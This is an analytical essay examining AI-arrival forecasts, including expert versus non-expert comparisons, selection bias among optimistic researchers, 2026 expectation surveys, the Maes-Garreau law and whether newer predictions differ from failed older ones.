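1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

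Non-experts in general could therefore have been 15 points less likely than experts to choose the 16-to-25-year range, or 26 points more likely.

Suppose 34% of experts really choose this range. A study with groups of 62 and 33 predictions would have an 80% chance of detecting a higher share among non-experts only if that share were at least about 63%. Detecting a ten-point difference that reliably would take about 370 predictions in each group, but the whole dataset has 95.

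The share of predictions in one range can also be the same for groups with very different expectations, and collecting more predictions wouldn't fix this. For example, two imaginary groups could have median guesses of 14 and 28 years, with each group's guesses following a log-normal curve and about two-thirds of them within a factor of two of the median. About 25% of each group would say 16 to 25 years, because that range is slightly above the first median and slightly below the second. Comparing the medians would show the difference.

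The graphs also compared how many years away people thought AI was, rather than the dates they predicted, so groups with identical graphs can still differ in accuracy. Two people who both say "twenty years" predict dates decades apart if they make their predictions decades apart.

A difference between the two groups' dates doesn't show that one group is more accurate. If one group predicts 2033, the other predicts 2051 and AI arrives in 2042, both are wrong by nine years.

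### Sorting people by what they do

The closest thing to a corrected comparison uses the edited dataset, in which AI Impacts sorted predictors into four groups by their apparent research areas and activities. It separated people who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers. The table covers predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Predictions | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
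| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median for all 41 is 2042. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives 2031 for futurists, a discrepancy that makes no practical difference.

The median predictions of AGI researchers and researchers in other areas of AI were 18 years apart. The most optimistic AGI researchers predicted dates only about five years earlier than the most optimistic researchers in other areas, but among the least optimistic the gap was at least 60 years. The groups therefore differ mainly in how many people expect a very long wait.

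Part of the 18-year gap could be due to when people made their predictions. If AGI researchers mostly made theirs early in the 2000s and other AI researchers mostly made theirs later, both groups could have expected AI in the same number of years and still named different dates. AI Impacts hadn't checked this. The predictions span at least 12 years, so timing could explain much of the gap, but only if most of the AGI researchers made their predictions near the start of that period and most of the others near the end.

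Among predictions made before 2000, the median date was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists. These dates don't by themselves show that the AI researchers were far more optimistic. Most of them made their predictions very early, when "in twenty years" still meant the 1980s, and AI Impacts thinks this explains at least part of the gap.

The medians for futurists and others are each based on six predictions. With a random sample of six people, the whole range from the earliest answer to the latest is needed to capture the larger group's true median about 95% of the time. The median of 2101 for "others" is therefore a very rough estimate, especially since the six weren't a random sample.

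After Grace reported the error, Armstrong compared the four groups himself. He used time to AI, which avoids the problem with dates, and included predictions from before 2000. He gave only percentages, but they fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, and the table adds the numbers those sizes imply.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% (7 of 13) | 8% (1 of 13) |
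| Other AI researchers | 27% (6 of 22) | 23% (5 of 22) |
| Futurists | 47% (7 of 15) | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Others | 13% (1 of 8) | 50% (4 of 8) |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought AGI researchers looked optimistic and fairly similar to futurists, while the "others" looked pessimistic. The last row seems to rest on eight people, so one different answer could have changed its percentages by 12 or 13 points. Even the gap between the two groups of researchers, 54% against 27%, has a margin of error of about 33 points.

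With better labels, a simple division into experts and non-experts would probably still have shown little difference, as in 2012. The two groups of researchers together have 13 of 35 predictions in the 10-to-25-year range (37%), while futurists and others together have 8 of 23 (35%). This similarity is weak support for the original claim, because the margin of error is about 25 points and each side combines a more optimistic group with a less optimistic one. An average for "experts" can hide disagreements among them that are about as large as their disagreements with anyone else.

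The difference seems to have been smaller in the Future of Humanity Institute's 2011 survey. AI Impacts notes that people who worked in computer science didn't have very different views from people in other parts of academia. But AI Impacts hadn't looked at this in detail, and computer science is much broader than AI.

### Better information, or optimists choosing the field?

If AGI researchers do expect AI sooner than their colleagues, it may be because they are closer to the work and know something others don't. Or people may go into AGI research because they already think it will succeed soon.

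AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives the second explanation. People's expectations about AI depend partly on what they know about it and partly on other things, such as their general optimism and their beliefs about the history of technology. Optimists are more likely to enter AI research, and the most optimistic AI researchers are more likely to move into AGI. People in these fields would then predict earlier dates even if their training taught them nothing about timelines.

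Suppose five people start with hunches that AI is 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 years away. The two most optimistic become AI researchers, and what they learn leads each to add ten years. They now predict 30 and 50 years, an average of 40, while the three outsiders still average 80. If all five had received the same training, their average would have been 70. The researchers' average is 30 years earlier than that, even though their training was sound and made them more cautious.

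The example also shows how the bias is divided between the groups. Before any training, the two future researchers averaged 30 years and the other three averaged 80, a gap of 50. The average for everyone was 60, so the future researchers were 30 years below it and the outsiders 20 years above it. In general, if a fraction *f* of people enter the field,

bias of those who enter = (1 − *f*) × gap between the groups' first hunches.

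Here *f* is 0.4, which gives 0.6 × 50 = 30 years. If one person in a hundred enters the field, the researchers have 99% of the bias and the outsiders almost none. AI Impacts also says that most of the bias should be in the smaller group.

AI Impacts estimated the size of the bias from the gaps between groups in the MIRI dataset. The gap was roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and other people. AI Impacts reasoned that the bias is probably no larger than these gaps, and concluded that expert predictions are likely to be too optimistic "by roughly decades".

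The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. The gaps are meant to be an upper limit, so the bias could be much smaller if some of the difference comes from better information or from other biases, such as wishful thinking. The second gap also relies on the six "others". But the bias could also be larger than the gaps. In the example, training made the researchers more cautious, which hid some of the bias by shrinking the visible gap from 50 years to 40. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could make predictions earlier or later. The evidence supports a bias towards early dates, but a bias of a few years would fit it almost as well as one of two decades.

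The bias affects combined results because some groups make many more predictions than others. Of the 41 predictions since 2000, 29 came from AGI or other AI researchers. According to AI Impacts, 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at these researchers, and about half of those at AGI researchers. The median of all these forecasts therefore mostly reflects the views of people who chose to work on AI.

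The argument applies less to forecasts made with an explicit method that others can check, since a forecaster's optimism has fewer ways to affect the result. But forecasters often rely on personal judgement at the most important step, as they did in the "enough computing power" predictions.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people for a date before they enter the field and again some years later. If future AGI researchers already expect AI unusually soon as first-year students, that would suggest selection. If they start out like other students and change their minds as they learn more, that would suggest information, or perhaps the influence of their colleagues. Comparing how well the groups predict events a year or two away would help distinguish information from colleagues' influence. The MIRI dataset can't be used to separate the explanations this way because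 it rarely records the same person's views at both times.

In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts named only two plausible sources of substantial bias: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It still guessed that AI predictions were "potentially fairly informative", though less reliable than many other kinds of prediction.

### Experts and the public in 2026

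In newer studies, researchers avoid the missing column problem by choosing their groups before asking any questions. They also ask everyone at about the same time, so differences in predicted dates can't come from some people having made their predictions decades before others.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from five groups. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the study, and several of its authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. The groups were economists recruited from universities and conferences on AI and the economy, employees of organisations that build leading AI models, policy researchers from American think tanks, "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and a sample of the general public.

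Everyone gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to human-level AI. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, but nobody had to be using AI for it.

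Karger and colleagues concluded that differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. The median respondent in every group expected substantial progress by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to the moderate and rapid scenarios combined.

This claim is weaker than the 2012 claim, though it sounds similar. Suppose two groups of equal size give average dates 18 years apart, and the dates within each group have a standard deviation of 30 years. Each group's average is 9 years from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 9² = 81, compared with 30² = 900 within them. The difference between the groups therefore accounts for only about 8% of the total variance (81 / 981). A gap as large as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers could be real, yet knowing which group someone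 belongs to would help only a little in predicting their forecast.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, found a much larger gap between the company's staff and American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

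*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered in August 2026. With groups that large, the margin of error on the 52-point gap is about two points, about a tenth of the margin in the 2012 comparison. If the views in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the two averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.6 in the invented example with an 18-year gap.

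The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Karger and colleagues included people from several AI organisations and asked mostly about the economy, where even very capable AI might take years to have much effect. The Anthropic survey covered one company, and this question was only about what AI would be able to do. Neither study asked for the date of human-level AI, so their results can't be added to the MIRI dataset or compared directly with its medians.

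The Anthropic survey raises the same question about information and selection. Staff may see results before the public does, and they may have learned to get more out of the technology. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that it lets them do a task in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of the staff. But people who expect rapid progress also have more reason to join an AI company, and those who join have a financial interest in its success.

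*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do and differed mainly about the future. This counts a little against the idea that staff simply know more, because if they had better information about current systems, one would expect the groups to disagree about those systems too. But the survey can't rule out that staff know more about how quickly those systems are improving.

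Both groups should learn by the end of 2030 whether they were right about a Nobel-level discovery, if people can agree on what counts as one. Most predictors in the MIRI dataset had to wait much longer for feedback.

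## Do people predict that AI will arrive just before they die?

People may also choose dates that suit them personally. Kevin Kelly proposed the best-known version of this idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog, The Technium. He defined a person's Maes-Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true while that person is still alive, and put it one year before the end of their life expectancy. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology" fall by that point.

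### Where the law came from

Pattie Maes noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers, known as uploading. They thought a superhuman AI would quickly work out how to do it, so they only had to stay alive until someone built one. In 1993 Maes gave a talk on the subject, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz. Rodney Brooks was there and described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading and compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the years matched for all of them.

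Nobody can check this. Kelly says that Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, and the Ars Electronica catalogue lists a different text by her, on building artificial creatures. Brooks doesn't say how close two years had to be to count as a match, or how many people she found, which matters because a perfect result is much easier to get with five people than with fifty.

Joel Garreau noticed the same hope while reporting for his book *Radical Evolution*, and thought it applied to other technologies too. He suggested that once people can imagine building something, they tend to expect it within their own lifetimes. Kelly then collected predictions of the Singularity, with a researcher's help, and compared them with the predictors' birth dates. Even on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100, the Singularity would come before the predictor died in only half of the cases,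 which is short of "most".

Kelly's law is also weaker than the story behind it. He wrote that the dates Maes's colleagues gave seemed to cluster right before their expected deaths, but the law says only that dates fall within a lifetime. There are three separate claims here:

- AI will arrive within the predictor's lifetime.
- AI will arrive close to the end of it.
- Older people expect AI in fewer years than younger people do.

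A 30-year-old who expects AI in ten years fits the first claim but not the second. The third claim follows from the second because older people have fewer years left to live.

### Within a lifetime

The MIRI dataset includes predictors' ages, but Armstrong at first missed them because they were in a file he hadn't been looking at. Sotala used them to test the law in a comment on *AI timeline predictions*. He found 65 predictions where either the predictor's age was on record or the predicted date was so late that the predictor would obviously be dead. Of these, 31 (48%) put AI within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 80. Some people had made several predictions, so he also did the count with only each person's earliest. Of those 46 predictions, 19 (41%) were within the predictor's lifetime.

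Both shares are probably too low because of how Sotala chose the predictions. When he didn't know someone's age, he could include a very late date but not an early one, so these predictions could only count against the law. He later published the figures for 37 people, apparently the ones whose ages he knew. If so, the share is 19 of 37, or 51%.

About half of the predictors expected to live to see AI, but that doesn't suggest a bias. The median time to AI in the edited data is 30 years, and a 50-year-old who will live to 80 has 30 years left. If a group of people around that age gave dates without considering their own deaths, about half of the dates would fall within their lifetimes.

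Even a large majority wouldn't prove that people hope AI will save them. Kelly also explained his law by suggesting that people find it hard to picture the world after they die, so their forecasts tend to fall within their own lives.

### Close to the end

To test the second claim, Sotala subtracted each person's expected year of death from the date they gave for AI. A gap of −20 means the person predicted AI 20 years before their expected death. Under the strict form of the law, every gap would be close to zero. Kurzweil fits it almost perfectly. He was born in 1948, so he would reach 80 in 2028, and he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029.

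Few other predictions fit the pattern as well. In the 2012 post, 6 of the 37 gaps (16%) were no more than five years in either direction. In the full paper, Armstrong and Sotala counted 12 of 55 (22%). The paper probably included several predictions from some people, while the post used only the first from each.

That choice can matter a lot for one person. I. J. Good was born in 1916, so his assumed year of death is 1996, though he lived until 2009. His 1962 prediction that AI would arrive in 1978 has a gap of −18 and counts against the law, while his 1970 prediction of 1994 has a gap of −2 and supports it.

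Sotala's 37 gaps run from −41 to 184 years. The table groups most of them into eleven-year ranges, and the middle range is the one that best fits the law.

| Gap between AI and expected death | Predictions |
|---|---|
| AI at least 28 years before | 4 |
| 17 to 27 years before | 4 |
| 6 to 16 years before | 7 |
| Within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6 to 16 years after | 4 |
| 17 to 27 years after | 2 |
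| AI at least 28 years after | 10 |

If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, the middle row would have the most predictions. It has six, but the row above it has seven. The gaps in the middle row are −5, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so half of these people expected AI to come slightly too late to help them, which would be odd if they hoped it would save them.

The median gap is 2, meaning the typical predictor expected AI two years after their own death. A median this close to zero can be a coincidence, so it supports the law less strongly than it first appears to. For example, if three people aged 30, 50 and 70 all expect to live to 80 and all predict AI in 30 years, their median gap is zero, but only the 50-year-old expects AI to arrive around the time they die.

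| Age | Years left | Gap if all three say "30 years" | Gap if all three follow the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | −20 | 0 |
| 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The median gap is zero in both columns, even though the people who all said "30 years" ignored their own ages. The real gaps are more widely spread, with 18 of the 37 at least 20 years from zero.

Still, six gaps near zero could be more than chance would produce, and the table of gaps alone isn't enough to tell. A commenter on the post suggested the right comparison, pairing ages and predictions at random. One would keep each person's age, shuffle the times to AI among the 37 people, work out the new gaps and count how many fall within five years of zero. Several thousand shuffles would show how often chance alone produces six or more. If it rarely does, people's predictions are probably related to their own lifespans. Shuffling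 times to AI is better than shuffling calendar dates, which could leave someone writing in 2010 predicting AI for 1980.

For the three people who follow the law, there are six ways to assign the times. Only one gives three gaps of zero, and the average across all six is one gap of zero. Shuffling the times of the three people who all say "30 years" changes nothing, so their one gap of zero is no evidence of a link with age.

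The reply to the commenter was that the real data looked roughly like random pairings, but this seems to have been a judgement by eye. As another rough check, the neighbouring rows of the table contain seven and four predictions, an average of 5.5, so six in the middle row is about what one would expect if predictions did not cluster there.

This also gives a rough limit on how many people could be following the law. If 15% of predictions fall near zero by chance, the paper's 22% would mean that about one predictor in twelve was following the law. The margin of error on the 22% is about 11 percentage points, so the share could be as high as about one in five. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the theory "was seen to be false". That is fair if the law is supposed to describe most people, but the data are consistent with it describing a few.

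Armstrong saw a possible hint of the law among people of about 50, who seemed slightly more likely to predict AI just within their lifetimes. He called it a very weak effect. The same pattern would appear if people of every age tended to predict AI in 20 or 30 years, because only people of about 50 have slightly longer than that to live.

### How long did they expect to live?

All of these figures depend on the assumption that people live to 80. Some predictors were already older than that, so Sotala treated them as if they would die at their current age. Any future date they predicted therefore counts as after their death, even if an 85-year-old expects AI next year. An age of 80 is also a little low for people in their seventies, since someone who reaches 70 in a rich country can expect to live to about 85.

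Maes used an age of 70 and Kelly used 100, so the table shows Sotala's gaps under other assumptions about lifespan. It shifts every gap by the same number of years, which is only approximate for the oldest predictors.

| Assumed age at death | AI within lifetime | AI within 5 years of death |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 11 of 37 (30%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| 75 | 16 of 37 (43%) | 9 of 37 (24%) |
| 80 | 18 of 37 (49%) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
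| 85 | 21 of 37 (57%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 90 | 23 of 37 (62%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |
| 100 | 27 of 37 (73%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |

(The published gaps put 18 people at or before their expected deaths at 80, one fewer than Sotala's own count.)

The first claim can seem false or clearly true depending on the assumption, while the second fits poorly under every assumption. Kelly's choice of 100 therefore made his law, as he worded it, look more accurate, but would have made the stricter version look less accurate.

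A test of wishful thinking should use how long the predictors themselves expected to live. A futurist who takes care of their health and trusts in medical progress may expect to reach 100, while someone whose parents died at 65 may not. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their life, but they expected to die at different ages, the gaps would be spread out even if the law were true. The dataset doesn't record these expectations, so researchers would have to ask people for them.

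### Do older people expect AI sooner?

The third claim doesn't require anyone to choose a lifespan, as long as it is about the same for everyone. If people expect AI at the end of their lives, then

time to AI = age at death − current age.

If people expected to die at 80 and predicted that AI would arrive just before then, a 40-year-old would predict AI in about 40 years and a 70-year-old in about 10. The predicted time to AI would fall by one year for each extra year of age, and if everyone followed this pattern exactly, the correlation between age and predicted time would be −1.

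In the edited dataset, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between people's age and their predicted time to AI, which is practically zero. Consistent with this, Sotala noticed that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes, as one would expect if young and old give similar times to AI but the young have longer to live.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because one extreme prediction can hide a strong relationship. If 64 people whose ages have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 12 years follow the law exactly, their correlation is −1. Adding a 50-year-old who predicts AI in a thousand years weakens it to about −0.10, and if that person is 60 instead, the correlation is almost exactly zero.

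The edited data contains such a prediction, the one for 3012. If AI Impacts included it, the correlation could be near zero whether or not the law holds for everyone else. AI Impacts allows for something like this when it says that the law may be very weak or "masked by some other effect". A rank correlation would mostly solve the problem because it uses only the order of the predictions, so a wait of a thousand years would simply rank as the longest.

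A later survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), avoids the problem in a different way. It surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues then tested whether the researchers' estimates depended on seniority, measured as years since starting a PhD. They used the logarithm of the time to AI and a method that gives less weight to unusual answers, so a few very long estimates couldn't dominate the result.

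Seniority made no clear difference. Researchers one standard deviation more senior predicted a wait about 10% longer, whereas the law implies a shorter one, but the margin of error runs from 15% shorter to 42% longer. Whether this rules out the strict law depends on how much the researchers varied in seniority. If the standard deviation was eight years and a typical wait was 45 years, the law would imply a wait about 18% shorter, just outside the margin. If the standard deviation was five years, it would imply a wait 11% shorter, within the margin.

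The survey could detect large differences between groups of researchers. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degrees in Asia expected these machines in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who studied in North America. Whatever causes that gap affects predictions far more than how close the researchers are to death.

### Would human-level AI save anyone?

Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that if the law comes from a wish to avoid death, it should apply most strongly to events that could save a person fairly directly, such as uploading or the Singularity. Human-level AI doesn't seem to be one of them, since a machine that can do a person's job can't necessarily keep anyone alive. AI Impacts therefore thinks the law may hold for some technologies but probably not for human-level AI.

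This is plausible, but it leaves the law with very little evidence. The best evidence for it is a lost dataset that we know about only from Brooks. The distinction is also less sharp for some predictors. Maes's colleagues thought that a superhuman AI would solve uploading almost at once, and anyone who expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI has nearly as much reason to want human-level AI before they die. Many of the futurists in the MIRI dataset may have thought this way. One could test the law on them alone, but the sample would be so small that the result would be very uncertain.

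AI Impacts takes the law's failure as some evidence that wishful thinking does not have a large effect on people's predictions, because this is one of the easier places to see such an effect. A large effect would make the predictions less trustworthy, since people's hopes have nothing to do with when AI will arrive.

The evidence is fairly weak, however, because wishful thinking needn't follow the law. A 30-year-old who longs for AI has no reason to predict that it will arrive when they are 79. If hope made everyone's predicted dates ten years earlier, it would affect young and old alike, so looking for a correlation with age or a cluster of predictions at the end of life would not detect it. The strict law requires a more specific kind of wishful thinking, in which people believe that AI is difficult and predict the latest date they can bear.

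Kelly's law covers only favourable predictions, but the tests included people regardless of what they thought of AI. Someone who fears AI might prefer a date safely after their own death. If the dataset includes both people who want AI soon and people who fear it, the effects of their wishes on their predictions could partly cancel out.

AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. This would detect kinds of wishful thinking unrelated to age. But the two beliefs could be linked for other reasons. For example, people who expect AI soon may go to work on it, and come to think well of it because it is their job. It would help to ask the same people about two technologies they consider equally difficult, only one of which could extend their lives. If they consistently gave the life-extending one an earlier date, and older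 people did so more than younger ones, that would be much better evidence for the pattern Maes thought she saw.

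## Do newer predictions differ from older and failed ones?

Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failed predictions, whose dates had passed by 2012 (more have expired since). Most were made before the "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest that Armstrong and Sotala place in the eighties and nineties. They graphed how many years away these 15 predictions had put AI and saw an "uncanny similarity" to their graphs of the whole dataset. They concluded that recent predictions quite possibly suffer from the same biases and errors.

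Armstrong had made the argument more forcefully in *AI timeline predictions*. He allowed that AI might be close this time, but thought it "extraordinarily unlikely" that unbiased, well-informed experts would give the same spread of dates as their mistaken predecessors.

The misread column matters little here, because whether a prediction has failed depends only on its date. But Armstrong and Sotala judged the similarity by eye, and they compared the 15 failures with all 95 predictions, including the failures themselves. Any difference in that comparison is only 84% as large as the difference between the failures and the other 80 predictions. Armstrong told a commenter that he avoided formal tests because, with so little data, they would only give "a spurious feeling of certainty".

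### Short predictions fail first

The comparison also has a selection bias, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an invented example. In a version of that example, three people make predictions in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010. One always says AI is 10 years away, one says 20 and one says 30. The table shows how their predictions stand at the end of 2010 if AI hasn't arrived.

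| Year of the prediction | "10 years" | "20 years" | "30 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | failed in 1990 | failed in 2000 | failed in 2010 |
| 1990 | failed in 2000 | failed in 2010 | open until 2020 |
| 2000 | failed in 2010 | open until 2020 | open until 2030 |
| 2010 | open until 2020 | open until 2030 | open until 2040 |

Three 10-year predictions, two 20-year predictions and one 30-year prediction have failed, so half of the failures are 10-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole list. The average predicted time to AI is about 17 years among the failures and 20 years overall. The two groups differ even though people's prediction habits never changed, because shorter predictions reach their deadlines sooner.

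The failures would match the whole list only if the people writing in 2010 were more hopeful than the people before them. Suppose nine people made predictions that year instead of three. Six would have to say 10 years and the other three 20. The list would then contain nine predictions of 10 years, six of 20 and three of 30, the same proportions as the failures.

A match between failed predictions and all predictions therefore suggests that prediction habits did change, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded from it. AI Impacts remarks that if past predictions were bad, this would seem to be good news about present ones. In the example, though, the change is towards even shorter predictions, so it is less clearly good news.

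The effect of this bias depends on how old the predictions are. A prediction from 2000 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 12 years away, while one from 1960 could have failed even if it put AI 50 years away. If the four groups in the example had been a hundred years apart, all predictions outside the last group would have failed, and the bias would disappear. AI Impacts notes that in the MIRI dataset the typical time to AI and the typical gap between predictions are both around twenty years, so the bias could be large.

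However, it may be smaller than in the example. Most of the 15 failed predictions were old enough to have had decades to fail, and Armstrong found no prediction from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away. This also explains the one difference he noticed between the graphs, that the failures include no very long predictions. The failures are largely the early predictions, so it makes more sense to compare early and late predictions directly.

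### Before and after 2000

AI Impacts calculated the correlation between the year of a prediction and its predicted time to AI, using minPY dates from its edited dataset. The correlation was 0.13, which means later predictors put AI very slightly further away. With about 60 predictions, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.37. The 2012 prediction that gives the year 3012 could alone explain why the correlation is positive, if AI Impacts included it.

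AI Impacts also split the predictions at 2000 and drew a cumulative curve of predicted time to AI for each group. The largest gap between the curves was about 15 percentage points. For example, if half of the early predictors expected AI within 30 years, between about 35% and 65% of the later ones did.

The largest gap between two such curves is the basis of a standard test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For groups of size *n*₁ and *n*₂, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than about

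1.36 × √( (*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁ × *n*₂) ).

AI Impacts' counts for the different kinds of predictor add up to 18 early and 41 late predictions, which gives a threshold of 38 points. The observed gap is far below that, but a large change could also produce a gap below the threshold.

Suppose people's guesses follow a log-normal curve with a median of 30 years and 22% of guesses beyond 75 years, roughly as in the edited data. If every guess doubled, the largest gap between the old and new curves would be only about 23 percentage points, and the test would usually miss the change. The guesses would have to more than triple before the true gap reached 38 percentage points.

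The small gap is still mild evidence against a big change in either direction. Even if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a largest gap of more than 20 points on average with groups of this size, so the two curves are a little closer than expected.

The predicted dates did move later, from a median of 2024 for the early predictions to 2042 for the late ones, as one would expect if people kept predicting that AI was about the same number of years away.

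The mix of predictors also changed. Futurists made 8 of the 18 early predictions but only 6 of the 41 late ones, while the share from AI and AGI researchers rose from 39% to 71%. If one group had become more hopeful and the other less so, the overall curves might hardly show it.

### The six earliest predictions

The earliest predictions look different from later ones. All six from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, and 30 years is the median for the whole edited dataset. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the very early predictors were systematically more optimistic.

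That figure assumes that someone chose 1980 as the cut-off before looking at the data. AI Impacts says it chose 2000 "without conscious attention to the data", beyond knowing that there had been plenty of predictions since then. It doesn't say the same about 1980. Few predictions date from around 1980, which makes it a natural place to draw a line, but people find such gaps by looking at the graph. Anyone who scans a graph for unusual groups has a better than 1 in 64 chance of finding one.

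Six predictions all above the median would presumably have attracted attention too, so the relevant chance is that all six fall on the same side, which doubles it to 1 in 32. The six are also not fully independent. The field was small, and when Minsky wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people within a lifetime, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. If the six are only as informative as four independent predictions, the chance that they all fall on the same side is 1 in 8.

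The histories of AI support the finding better than this calculation does. Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and found reasons for it that don't depend on the dataset. Some early researchers thought that a program able to play great chess would reveal the core of human thought. Others expected to work out how people think within years. People who believed these things would very likely have published short timelines.

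This conclusion applies to the people who published dates, not to the whole field, because Michie's 1972 poll found researchers no more optimistic than those in recent surveys.

### The quiet years

A long gap follows these early predictions. Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in the collection, those by Moravec and Waltz. A commenter who redrew Armstrong's graph of the original data saw a similar gap, from about 1978 to 1994.

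According to Muehlhauser, most AI researchers had realised by the early to mid 1970s how hard human-level AI was likely to be, and had become wary of promising it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report, which the British government cited when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he was a first-year student in 1974, but that by the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, its demonstrations had turned out to be only simple ones.

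Excitement about AI returned in the 1980s, but few people predicted when human-level AI would arrive. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, largely by selling expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Muehlhauser thinks the enthusiasm was mainly about these products, though he calls the evidence mixed. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned their colleagues against exaggeration, and the moderator, Drew McDermott, used the phrase "AI Winter" for the collapse they feared. The forecasts by Moravec and Waltz had little to do with these events, since both men relied on the growth of computing power.

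The gap in the data between the 1960s and the 1990s makes it hard to say that predictions stayed the same over time. If researchers in 1980 thought AI was sixty years away but didn't say so, the data would be missing the period when expected timelines were longest. A graph would then show two optimistic groups with nothing in between, and predictions would seem not to have changed.

It also affects the comparison at 2000. Muehlhauser counts five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971, and three more up to 1992. If his counts and AI Impacts' refer to the same list, the remaining ten or so of the 18 "early" predictions would mostly date from 1993 to 1999, just before the late group begins. Two groups so close in time would probably look similar even if people's forecasting habits had changed since the 1960s.

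### Platt's law

The idea of a constant distance came up again in 2021, in a dispute about a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the brain, and gave a median arrival date of around 2050. Yudkowsky found this date suspicious and cited the writer Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always put AI thirty years away.

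In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an attempt to check Platt's thirty-year rule. Matthew Barnett drew the rule's line on AI Impacts' data, and it looked like a good fit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, objected that people judging by eye were ignoring the outliers. Barnett then fitted a trend line to all the predictions, and it did not match Platt's. When he excluded predicted dates after 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, the match improved and the median forecast was 25 years away.

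Leaving out those dates helps the rule, because it removes only long predictions and sets a tighter limit on recent ones. A prediction made in 1960 could be up to 140 years ahead and stay in the data, compared with 85 years for one made in 2015. Alexander also considered a weaker rule, that the average predicted date moves back by about a year every year. He thought this was roughly true when comparing 1960 with the present, but not obviously true after 1980.

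Individual forecasts fit Platt's rule only loosely. Moravec wrote in 1988 that AI would arrive by 2010, 22 years later. In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted exactly thirty years, but he knew about the rule and may have been joking.

Karnofsky made a more basic objection in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. His own median was about 2060, which would make "a few decades" a good answer for the last few decades, so a new forecast's resemblance to such answers did little to discredit it. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, a forecast of "thirty years" will have been exactly right if made in 2005 but forty years too early if made in 1965.

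### When the same answer is reasonable

Giving the same number of years every time can even be rational. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already been working on it. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is

0.965ⁿ.

If a forecaster gives AI a 3.5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived, the chance that it still hasn't arrived falls to 51% after 19 years and 49% after 20, so the forecaster's median is about 20 years. If AI hasn't arrived by then, the next year's chance is still 3.5% and the median is again about 20 years away. The forecaster would predict 1980 if asked in 1960, 2000 if asked in 1980, and 2020 if asked in 2000.

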